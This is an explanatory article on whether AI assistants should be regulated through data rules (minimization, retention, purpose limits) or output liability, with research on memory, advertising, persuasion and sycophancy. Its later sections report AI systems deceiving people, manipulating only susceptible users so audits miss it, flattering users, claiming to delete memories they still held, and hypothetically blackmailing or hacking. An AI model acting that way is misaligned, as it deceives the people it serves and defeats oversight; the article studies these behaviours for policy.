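# Regulating AI assistants through data practices instead of output content

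## What does it mean to regulate an assistant's data instead of its output?

An AI assistant is a product that converses with its user using a large language model, a program that generates text one small piece at a time. AI assistants include general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, companion bots that play a friend or partner, and agents that act through a user's email and other accounts. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026). Many of them discuss their health, money and relationships with it.

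Lawmakers can regulate an AI assistant's data or its output. A data rule limits what personal data the company offering the assistant may collect, keep or use, whatever the assistant says. Output liability makes that company legally responsible for harm caused by the assistant's words or actions. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) found both approaches in the United States early that year. State legislators were writing bills about what chatbots say, while plaintiffs were suing over chatbots' recordings of conversations. Supporters of each approach propose it as a remedy for manipulation and for personalization that works against the user.

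### The path of one message

In a hypothetical case, a woman uses an assistant that shows ads. In March she asks it how to deal with overdue credit-card bills. In April she mentions her insomnia, and in May she writes that she and her husband have separated. In June she opens a new conversation and asks whether she should take out a loan to pay off her cards.

The model that answers her retains nothing from the spring. Training fixed its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and chatting does not change them. Engineers call such a model "stateless", as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*, and any memory is stored in the application around it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) compares this to handing the model its notes again and again. Even within a single conversation, the application has to resend the earlier messages, or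 a summary of them, with each new one.

Information about a user can therefore reach the model by only a few routes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) sorts them by whether the information is in the model's parameters, in the text the model is currently processing, or in an external store. The June conversation contains little besides one question about a loan.

Stored memory, which is information about a user that the application keeps outside the model and puts back into later conversations, supplies far more. When OpenAI introduced the feature in April 2024, ChatGPT relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, to save a note. In April 2025 the company added a background process that draws material from past chats without being asked. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a new memory system built on that process, which the company began to roll out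 in June 2026.

Automatic notes were already the norm before the 2026 change. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched the user's message just before each memory entry for phrases such as "remember this", in several languages and allowing for typing errors. More than 95% of the entries followed a message with no such phrase. This search would miss requests worded differently, so the true share of automatic notes may be somewhat lower. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health data, and the memory feature tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. For example, a remark about a few bad nights could become a permanent entry about a sleep disorder.

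Some of the data an application stores is inferred. *PromptPET* (2026), a paper on disguising personal details in prompts, describes how assistants increasingly turn accumulated history into a profile of the user's interests, goals and beliefs. These inferences can be wrong. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A poorly designed memory system might infer that the user no longer has the allergy and base later recommendations on that mistake.

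Leaked system prompts, the instructions a provider places before a conversation, suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually load a fixed set of stored memories when each conversation starts, according to *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in assistants. This often helps the user. In OpenAI's own demonstration, memory changes the response to a request for help with a trip to Singapore from a standard tourist itinerary to one built around wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and a dislike of cramped restaurant seating. In the same way, the model could receive the loan question with a few lines above it about the debts, the insomnia and the separation.

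Connected accounts add material the user never typed into the chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for August 2026 describe tasks that start when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives, and a browser that can work on some websites where the user has signed in. If the woman had linked her inbox, a payment reminder from her card company could become part of the conversation too.

After the model has answered, copies of the exchange remain. Zweifel-Keegan points out that a provider's logs may include hidden intermediate steps, in which the system looks up details about the user and inserts them into the woman's question. How long those logs last depends on the company. Providers may also use them to train a later model, which leaves traces of her words spread across its parameters. Loomba and Leong explain that the difference between saved memory and a trained model matters legally, because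 saved memory usually sits in a database that a company can search, correct and delete from, while the contents of a trained model are opaque.

Advertising is another way a user's data can affect what they see. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026 (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026), and by October it offered them in 89 countries. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a system separate from the model picks each advertisement. It can draw on past chats and memory if the user has those settings on. With personalization off, it uses the current chat but no earlier ones. OpenAI states that advertisements do not influence answers, that advertisers never see conversations, and that no advertisements appear near conversations about health. Financial companies may advertise if they meet its criteria. A lender's offer could therefore realistically appear beneath an answer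 about loans, and the user's settings determine whether three months of private conversations may help select it.

### Where each rule applies

Data minimization means collecting and processing only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. It applies when data enters the system, whether the application is writing a memory entry, drawing an inference or reading a connected inbox. If the purpose is to help with household bills, the provider would have to explain why it needs a permanent note on the user's marriage.

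A retention limit caps how long the provider may keep personal data. It applies to everything stored between conversations, including memory entries and logs. The debts from March can affect the answer in June only if the provider still has them on record.

Purpose restriction bans a provider from using data gathered for one purpose, such as answering a question, for another, such as advertising. It applies when the provider sends chat data to the advertising system, uses it to train a new model or sells it to an outside buyer. The provider may still store the data and use it to answer questions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains versions of all three rules.

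Drafters of such a rule must also decide what counts as data. Zweifel-Keegan warns that a law about "inputs" and "outputs" alone may miss some of the risks, because so much happens between them. California's privacy statute goes further on one point. Loomba and Leong note that it treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information. The statute would cover an entry that the woman is probably short of money, even if she had never written that.

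Output liability applies after an answer or action has reached someone and done harm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Lin discusses, a tribunal held the airline liable for misinformation from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The claim rested on the wrong answer, not on how the airline handled the customer's data. American providers may also have a defence under Section 230, the 1996 statute that stops courts from treating online services as the publisher of information that others provide.

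### Manipulation, persuasion and personality

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and arguments that the listener can examine and reject. An assistant that compares the loan's interest rate with the rate on the woman's cards and shows the arithmetic is using persuasion, but if it promises that she will finally sleep once the money arrives, it is exploiting her exhaustion.

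The second answer would be manipulative even if the loan turned out well. Akbulut and colleagues define process harm as the damage that manipulation does to a person's ability to reason and decide, and outcome harm as a change in belief or behaviour that leaves the person worse off. They also distinguish manipulation from coercion, which restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which rearranges them.

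Real cases are harder to sort. One common test is whether the influence bypasses reason, but *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that charm and peer pressure can be manipulative without seeming to bypass it. The chapter on manipulation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also covers forms of persuasion that some people regard as neutral or even beneficial, because the line between manipulation and legitimate influence is hard to draw.

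Personalization means adapting an assistant's answers to what the provider knows or infers about a particular user. It produced the better Singapore itinerary. Personalization becomes harmful when it works against the user's interests, for example by exploiting a weakness or confirming a delusion. Harmful personalization and manipulation often coincide, since manipulation has typically depended on information that one party collects and uses against another (*Manipulation and the AI Act*, 2025).

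*Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), a brief from the Future of Privacy Forum, a US non-profit, distinguishes personalization from personality, meaning an assistant's human-like traits, such as its tone, its style and sometimes an invented life story. A companion bot with no memory can still plead with a user not to log off. The brief lists manipulation, over-reliance and emotional dependency among the risks of human-like design, even where the system uses no personal data.

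Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse, belongs largely on the personality side. Berrick and Gray trace it partly to a training method that rewards a model for answers people like. If the woman words her question as though she hopes for a yes, the assistant may say yes for that reason alone, even without a stored profile of her.

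Personality and personalization reinforce each other. A warm manner encourages people to confide, and an assistant seems to care when it brings up something they confided last month. But the two tend to raise different legal issues. Berrick and Gray find that personalization mainly engages privacy and data protection law, while many of the early injury suits over chatbots concern their human-like influence. A data rule could remove the insomnia and the separation from the data used for the June answer, but it would not change the assistant's tone.

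### What each rule would ask about the loan

A regulator who enforces data rules could examine the loan case before the woman has borrowed anything. The regulator could ask whether the provider needed to record her separation to help with her bills, and why it still held the March messages in June. The regulator could also ask whether her chats about debt were used to select the lender's advertisement or train a new model, and whether she had agreed to either use. Answering these questions would not require reading the answer she received, and a provider that broke the rules would still be in breach even if its advice was good.

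A court hearing a liability claim would start with the assistant's answer. Suppose the assistant recommended the loan and she can't keep up the payments. The court would ask whether the advice was false or misleading, whether she relied on it, and whether it caused her loss. It might also ask whether the provider could have foreseen the harm and prevented it with a warning or a different design. The stored profile could serve as evidence, for instance that the provider had reason to know how vulnerable she was, but holding the profile would not in itself make the provider liable.

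Legislators can combine data rules with other approaches. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots (Utah Code, 2025) bars suppliers from selling or sharing what users type, with some exceptions. According to Berrick and Gray, the law also forbids suppliers to use that input to select advertisements, and it regulates output by requiring the chatbot to disclose that it is an AI and requiring a disclosure for any advertising within a conversation. The People-First Chatbot Bill, a model bill from the Consumer Federation of America, combines data rules with liability. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the bill would stop providers from exploiting personal data to manipulate people and would make them liable for the harms their products cause.

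The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* identifies six themes in the chatbot bills of 2026, including data protection and liability. The Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) lists data provisions ranging from minimization and encryption to bans on selling chat logs or using them for advertising. Where both kinds of duty exist, a company has to meet each separately. Baker Botts gives the example of a business that makes every disclosure California's companion-chatbot law requires but still faces a class action because its chatbot recorded visitors without their consent.

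## Why do some people treat privacy rules as safety rules?

Privacy law traditionally gives people some control over who knows what about them. Some campaigners and researchers argue that limits on data should also count as safety rules for AI assistants, because a company that holds less data about its users has less power to harm them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, made a general version of this case in a November 2023 white paper called *Privacy First*. Legislators were then writing separate bills about children's mental health, the decline of local news, TikTok and other worries. EFF argued that many of these problems stem from an industry that collects personal data to sell it or target advertising, and that one strong privacy law would do more good than the separate bills.

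Under the law EFF proposed, companies could process personal data only with opt-in consent, and only as far as strictly necessary to provide what the user asked for. They could not target ads based on people's online behaviour or charge extra for privacy, and individuals could sue over violations. EFF conceded that such a law "won't fix everything" and that children might still see things they shouldn't.

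*Privacy First* has only a few paragraphs on generative AI, and the only concern it treats as urgent is companies training models on their customers' private information. Other writers have since applied similar reasoning to assistants, making five arguments that a reader can accept or reject separately.

### Exploiting a weakness takes knowledge of it

One argument is that a system cannot exploit a weakness it does not know about. This argument assumes that detailed knowledge of a target helps a manipulator, and that an assistant gets much of its knowledge of a user from stored data. If both are true, limiting stored data also limits manipulation. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?*, a forum post addressed to AI safety researchers, argues that a manipulator needs a good simulation of the target, and that more data about the target produces a better one.

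Miranda Bogen runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, and used to work on AI policy at Meta. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, a guest essay on AI policy researcher Helen Toner's site, she worries about assistants that combine parts of life people used to keep apart. The same assistant might draft a user's work emails, interpret her blood tests and advise on her budget. Bogen asks what would stop it from using all of that when it negotiates with a life insurer for the user. Toner's introduction recalls an account of Facebook identifying moments when users felt worthless and selling that information to advertisers. A teenage girl who had just deleted a selfie, for example, might see ads for beauty products.

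Several replies to the forum post dispute that manipulating someone requires their personal data. One commenter, who had worked on machine learning for advertising, wrote that most people fall into groups and that a strategy tailored to the group is enough to manipulate its members. Privacy would then protect someone only if everyone similar to them kept their data private too. Another commenter pointed out that a future AI could build a generic model of human behaviour from the millions of people who don't mind sharing their data. The post also cited Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data for political targeting. A commenter objected that its data had been too crude to have any effect, and the post's author agreed to remove the example.

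A user can also reveal a weakness during the conversation. If the woman in the loan example writes that she is desperate and hasn't slept, the assistant has that information without a stored profile. So the argument for treating privacy rules as safety rules depends on how much stored data adds to the assistant's influence. Researchers can test this by comparing how far the same model sways people with and without access to their personal details.

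### Advertising and the incentive to prolong conversations

A second argument is that if a company earns more when users talk longer and reveal more, it has a reason to build an assistant that encourages both. A ban on selling chats or using them for advertising would remove that reason. EFF argued in 2023 that a ban on behavioural advertising would take away most of the incentive to collect children's preferences and use them to sell things.

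Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, the week it began testing advertisements. In her New York Times essay, *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she described ChatGPT's conversations as an "archive of human candor" that people created partly because they believed the system had no ulterior agenda. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's published principles but doubted that later ones would, because the revenue would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. She cited Facebook as a precedent because it had promised users a vote on policy changes and later dropped the votes.

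Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor with a commercial interest in the matter, makes a similar case in *Claude is a space to think*. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore stress, habits and other causes, while one with advertising would also have to consider whether there was something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept apart from the answers would encourage a company to keep users in the product longer, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, an article from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, connects this to alignment, the problem of making AI systems serve human interests. If a company tunes a model to earn advertising revenue, users have less reason to trust that accuracy comes before profit.

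OpenAI denies that it has this incentive problem. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the commitment "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Hitzig counters with reports that the company already optimizes for the number of daily users, which probably makes the model more flattering.

A purpose restriction on chat data might not remove the incentive. ChatGPT's ads can still use the current chat when personalization is off, and according to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI's European privacy policy requires consent only for personalized ads. Even if a law banned personalized ads, longer conversations would still leave more room for the other ads. Subscriptions create a related pressure. Bogen notes that large language models are fairly interchangeable, so companies want to accumulate personal data simply to make leaving harder.

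The restriction would also matter in some cases where users see no advertisements in the chat. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the platforms' official documentation as of May 2026 and lists ad targeting for Meta but no disclosed paid placement inside chats.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, opposes bans on targeted advertising in chatbots. Its August 2026 report by Alex Ambrose, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, criticizes two federal bills. The CHATBOT Act would ban targeted advertising on chatbots, and Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban all chatbot advertising to minors. Ambrose argues that advertising pays for free services, so a ban would hurt poorer households most. She adds that critics misunderstand the business, because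 companies usually don't sell personal data to advertisers, only the chance to reach a certain demographic. She would rather require chatbots to label paid content, as search engines and influencers already must.

Her point about how advertising works addresses the fear that companies sell conversations, but not Hitzig's concern, because a company that never shares a message can still profit from longer and more revealing chats. The point about cost is harder to dismiss, and Hitzig largely agrees with it. Hitzig does not oppose advertising itself, and suggests an independent board with binding authority over which conversations companies may use for targeting, or a surcharge on business customers to fund free access.

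The economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) supports part of each position. In the model, limiting advertising reduces the damage that ads do to answers, but it also cuts the revenue that funds quality, and the platform redesigns its plans in response. Under a moderate limit, some cheaper plans can still end up better for users overall. Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* covers an experiment in which Emma Lurie and colleagues used 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to be shown ads. The households that ITIF wants to protect would therefore also bear more of any harm from advertising.

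The dispute would be easier to settle if we knew whether advertising makes assistants more flattering or harder to leave than comparable subscription products, and whether free versions could be funded by ads that don't use past chats.

### Avoiding a definition of harmful speech

A law against harmful output has to identify which output is harmful, while a data retention limit applies equally to good advice and bad. EFF considers this a major advantage. It warned that the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill, would let state attorneys general sue over content they believed harmful to young people, which in many states could include information about abortion medication or transgender healthcare. In its review of 2023, EFF said that well-written privacy laws can withstand constitutional scrutiny.

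ITIF shares the worry about definitions. Ambrose argues that a vague duty to prevent harm would lead companies to block useful material on suicide or eating disorders, and that a reply one user finds polite may seem sycophantic to another. Yet she also rejects a ban on targeted advertising, which shows that someone can distrust speech rules without concluding that data rules should replace them.

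Data rules also have to distinguish between kinds of data, and the legal scholar Daniel Solove doubts that they can do this well. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) finds that the "sensitive" categories some laws give extra protection, such as health, religion and political opinion, are arbitrary and hard to separate from other data. Machine learning makes this worse because it can infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones. The woman in the loan example might never mention her separation, but questions about one-bedroom flats and changing the name on a gas bill could reveal it. Many laws protect such inferences too, and Solove argues that nearly all personal data then becomes sensitive, which would put most organizations in breach.

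He concludes that legislators cannot tell what to regulate from the data alone, and should make protection proportionate to the harm and risk that come from collecting, using or transferring it. If he is right, supporters of data rules still have to define harm.

Solove's objection applies most strongly to rules that single out categories of data, such as a ban on memory entries about health. A retention limit that covers every chat doesn't need categories. Purpose restriction already regulates how data is used, which is close to what Solove recommends, although he would still want its strictness to depend on the risk. Data minimization is more vulnerable to the objection because someone has to judge what an all-purpose assistant needs to know.

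Much of this argument therefore depends on the law. Courts will have to decide whether limiting the use of chat data regulates a business practice or restricts speech, and regulators will have to show that they can apply the word "necessary" to a product that helps with almost anything.

### Acting before anyone is hurt

Supporters of data rules value the chance to intervene early because compensation cannot undo a suicide and people who have been manipulated may never find out. EFF argues that companies find it harder to discriminate when they have never recorded the characteristics they would use to target people. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, a guest article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests automatically deleting conversation histories after three months. In the loan example, this could remove the March messages before June.

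A rule that required deleting conversations would remove the information in them only if it also covered whatever the application had extracted. Bogen notes that users may have to delete a memory and the original conversation separately. In her team's tests, a system sometimes reported that it had removed a memory, then revealed when questioned further that it still had the information. A reader tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT and could not.

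Bogen gives another reason to act on data early. Safety testers usually examine a model by itself, but some risks arise only when the model draws on a person's accumulated history. A test before release may miss an answer that the model would give only to a user with particular stored memories.

Liability can also prevent harm, since companies change their products to avoid being sued. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* describes how Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, introduced a more restrictive model for minors after the family of 14-year-old Sewell Seltzer III sued it, and later announced an end to open-ended chats for under-18s. Those changes may protect other children, but they came after Seltzer's death. Data rules also restrict uses that would never hurt anyone, such as remembering a traveller's dislike of crowded restaurants.

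The argument's strength depends on how quickly regulators enforce privacy rules and how many serious harms involve stored data. If regulators apply a rule three years after a product's launch, it may take effect no sooner than a lawsuit would.

### Hostile actors and misaligned models

Data that a company never stored cannot be stolen from it. EFF used this reasoning to oppose a ban on TikTok, arguing that if every company held less data, all governments, including China's, would have less to buy, steal or force companies to hand over. The OECD.AI article applies the same reasoning to assistants, since an attacker who breaches one gains access to everything its users have confided, and courts may be able to order the release of particular conversations. It cites a study of 300 AI tools in which over 4% of prompts and 20% of uploaded files contained confidential information.

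Information can also reach outsiders without a breach. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a study by the Spanish research institute IMDEA in which six of nine chatbots passed chat titles or links to trackers (outside services that record people's online activity). When users rejected cookies, 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active. A title such as "Coping with debt after separation" would reveal a good deal even without the rest of the chat.

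Some writers extend the argument to misaligned models, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Bogen mentions that such a model, like a foreign adversary, could use intimate details for blackmail. *Is AI Safety dropping the ball on privacy?* imagines a far more capable system that hacks data centres or buys records through shell companies, then links the records using names, phone numbers and other identifiers. The paper proposes encryption that even the provider cannot unlock, and models that run on the user's device.

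The argument about human attackers is ordinary security reasoning, and it is hard to dispute that smaller stores of data leak less. The argument about misaligned models is more speculative. The forum post's author concedes that privacy helps only if an AI tries to deceive people or change their preferences, and would do little against one that attacked them directly. Even a deceptive model might not need the provider's archive. An agent with access to the woman's inbox could read her bank's emails there, even if the provider had deleted its own records. To assess this argument, researchers would need to find out how much stored records add to what a model learns from the conversation and connected accounts.

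### Harm that comes from the assistant's manner

Other critics accept much of this but think it misses the worst cases. The families of Sewell Seltzer and of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, brought nearly identical legal claims. According to Public Knowledge, they allege a defective design, a failure to warn and negligence in releasing the product without adequate safeguards. These claims concern how the chatbots behaved and what the companies did to make them safe. Only a further claim, about deceptive marketing, involves data. It alleges that the companies hid risks to exploit minors' data for profit.

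Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reaches a similar diagnosis from research at the non-profit Data & Society with people who use chatbots for emotional support. Participants knew they were talking to a machine and valued its constant affirmation, but the researchers found that this affirmation could also deepen distress or detachment from reality. Oduro wants legislators to restrict designs that discourage people from leaving or keep them in long emotional exchanges, and to treat reinforcing delusions as a safety failure. She also wants to ban the use of users' data for advertising, so she evidently doesn't see the two approaches as competing.

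ITIF also opposes rules on an assistant's manner, and cites a study in *Science* showing that users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. That finding supports the critics' case at least as well as ITIF's, because if people like bad advice that flatters them, a company can produce it by following their preferences, without a stored profile or an advertiser.

Defenders of data rules can reply that how an assistant talks to users is connected to the records it keeps on them. Advertising may reward flattery, and memory may let an assistant return to a user's delusion day after day. Toner writes that basic personalization features played a part in some of the cases in which chatbots drove users to psychosis, divorce or suicide. Researchers could check chat logs to see whether the most damaging replies drew on earlier conversations. They could also switch off a model's memory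 and test whether it still endorses the same false beliefs.

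## Does personal data make an assistant more manipulative?

Researchers have tested the same models with and without information about the user, in political debates, questions about personal conflicts and thousands of artificial test conversations. In most of these experiments, the model produced a large part of the measured effect without personal data. The data added anywhere from nothing measurable to more than half of the total effect, depending on the model and on what the researchers counted.

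### Political arguments

The best-known evidence that personal data helps a persuader comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people held short online debates on social and political questions against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the set-ups, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

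When GPT-4 had personal facts about participants, the odds that they would move toward its side were roughly 80% higher than with human opponents who lacked those facts. Without the facts, GPT-4 did not reliably beat the humans. Human debaters who received the facts did no better than those who didn't, so the information seems to have helped only an opponent that could use it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found much less benefit from personal data. Almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers varied the model's size, its instructions, its access to information about the participant, and its post-training, the extra training a developer gives a model after it has learned to produce text. Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions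 up to 27%. Giving the model information about the participant moved opinions by less than one additional percentage point.

Models in that experiment persuaded best when they filled the conversation with facts and evidence. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, a problem that limiting personal data would not fix.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. The 80% figure comes from comparing an informed AI with an uninformed human, so it combines the effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 has over an ordinary person in a debate. Hackenburg and colleagues compared informed and uninformed versions of the same model, which is the comparison that matters for a data rule. Salvi and colleagues' experiment also allows that comparison, but with about 150 people in each GPT-4 group, the estimate is imprecise.

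The scales also differ. Suppose 40% of people who debate a human end up agreeing more with their opponent. An 80% increase in the odds would raise that to about 55%, but many of those people might have moved by only one point on a five-point scale, so a large change in odds can go with a modest change in average opinion.

The models without personal data in the larger study were probably also harder to improve on, because they had instructions, and in some cases extra training, to be persuasive. A model that already makes a strong general case may gain little from knowing the listener's age and party. If so, personal data would help less as models get better at arguing, though that is an inference from two very different experiments.

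Combining the published studies doesn't yet settle whether personal data makes an assistant more manipulative. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Only one of its 12 estimates involved a personalized model, and that estimate, from Salvi and colleagues' experiment, was based on 300 people.

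The kind of personal data an assistant has may matter more than the amount. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people discuss a controversial topic, such as the value of space exploration, with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers randomly told the model to argue for or against and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. Participants found the assistant more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little or no effect, though introverts trusted the introverted assistant less.

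The matches in this experiment arose by chance, so the experiment measures what an assistant could gain by knowing a user's opinion. Users often state their opinion in the conversation. Knowing their personality was less useful, and an assistant would usually need a longer record to estimate it.

### Heart rate and advertisements

Some personal data exists only during the conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. The chatbot received the measurements in two of these conversations, which participants didn't learn until halfway through the session.

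Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole session, their opinions shifted at least one point toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements (53%) and in 12 of 46 without them (26%).

These differences are large for such a small study, and the data may not fully explain them. When the chatbot received the measurements, it also received instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues separated the effects of the data and the instructions. Judges noticed emotional adaptation in 251 of 252 comparisons when the model had both, in 38 when it had only the instructions, and in 7 when it had only the data.

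The chatbot's style changed too. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark when it had the measurements, against 92% when it didn't. People may have found the chatbot more convincing when it made statements than when it asked questions. Comparing it with a chatbot that had no sensor data but was told to be more assertive would test this.

After the researchers disclosed the sensing, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions shifted about as much as before. Disclosure always came in the second half, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the ratings. If the result holds up, telling people about the data might make them more critical of an assistant without protecting them from its influence. A retention limit would not help either, because the chatbot used the signals within seconds. Data minimization could help, because it would require a provider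 to justify collecting someone's pulse for a conversation about the cost of living.

Companies have the clearest reason to tailor messages when they advertise. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments comparing AI-written with human-written ads. In one, 400 people saw ads tailored to people high in openness or neuroticism, and preferred the AI's version 51.1% of the time, which is statistically a tie. In the other, 800 people saw untailored ads built on general appeals such as authority and scarcity, and chose the AI's version 59.1% of the time.

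Neither experiment compared a tailored ad with a generic one by the same author, so they can't show how much tailoring adds. They show that an AI can beat human advertisers without knowing anything about the reader. Meguellati and colleagues describe mixed earlier results on tailoring. Matz and colleagues found in four studies that ChatGPT's messages worked better when they matched the reader's psychological profile, while an experiment with GPT-3 found only modest gains over a well-written generic message.

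### Manipulation from instructions and training

In these studies the model argued openly for a position or a product. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to manipulation. In that study, 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some participants got an assistant with a hidden harmful aim, such as making them dependent on it or encouraging risky investments. Others got one with a hidden benevolent aim or no hidden aim. The researchers also varied whether the assistant had a profile of the participant's personality, values and circumstances.

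Participants whose assistant had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief. The researchers set that aim in the assistant's instructions, and a company could write similar instructions without holding any data on its users. In an earlier experiment that Shen and colleagues cite, Sabour and colleagues similarly found that a hidden incentive alone influenced people's financial and emotional decisions nearly as much as explicit psychological tactics did.

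The same study bears on the argument that more data lets a manipulator simulate its target better. Shen and colleagues had four models read each conversation and predict how far the participant's belief would change. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.46 when it was given only the conversation and the starting belief, and at 0.45 when it was also given the participant's demographics, personality scores and values. Only DeepSeek's correlation clearly improved, from 0.38 to 0.42.

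A detailed questionnaire added almost nothing to what the models could infer from a few minutes of chat. This weakens the simulation argument but doesn't refute it. A record of someone's debts and arguments over several months might reveal weaknesses that a personality test can't, and predicting a change of belief is a different task from causing one.

Models can also learn to manipulate users without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded such behaviour. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognize them and manipulate only them. This would make the manipulation hard to find in a random sample of conversations.

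Those users were simulations, but a milder version of the problem has since appeared in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It added that memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

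In these two cases, unlike in the persuasion experiments, ratings from many people changed the model itself, which could then flatter someone it had no data about. Deleting that person's history would not undo the change. A purpose restriction on training could have kept the ratings out of the model, but developers would have lost a signal they also use to improve answers.

### Memory and flattery

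The evidence that personal data makes assistants worse is stronger for sycophancy than for persuasion. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 38 American college students a chatbot to use for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics ranging from statistics homework to emotional well-being. The researchers then used these conversations to test five models.

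Each model answered ten questions about personal conflicts that ended with some version of "Was I wrong?". The researchers adapted the questions from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the writer was at fault. They counted an answer as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. Even with no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT 4.1 Mini 73%.

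The researchers then added a memory profile, a summary of what the student's conversations revealed. Sycophancy rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini, 33 for Claude and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1's sycophancy did not change significantly with either the profile or the full chat history. Llama 4 Scout's rose by 25 points with the full history but did not change significantly with the profile.

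Some of the increase in sycophancy doesn't depend on information about the user. When Jain and colleagues added unrelated ChatGPT-generated conversations without personal details, sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. In the two models they checked, sycophancy didn't vary significantly with how accurately the model could describe a student's personality. The profile also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and they suspect that this instruction mattered more than the student's details.

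The content of the data mattered more on political subjects. Students rated how closely explanations of subjects such as immigration and taxes reflected their own views. Giving the model their chat history made no overall difference, but when the model could infer a student's politics accurately, its explanations leaned toward them by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

*PersistBench* tests more directly whether the content of memory matters. Each of its 200 sycophancy questions pairs a neutral request with stored memories, including a belief that should not affect the answer. A model fails if at least one of three answers defers to that belief. The median failure rate across 18 models was 97.8%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, 59%, or 36% if only its first answer counted.

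The researchers then swapped the memories between questions in a smaller sample, so that each model had memories meant for a different question. Failure rates fell to between 6% and 42%. In a separate test of five models with no memories, the average failure rate was about 30%. The models were therefore responding to the particular beliefs in memory, not just to the presence of a profile.

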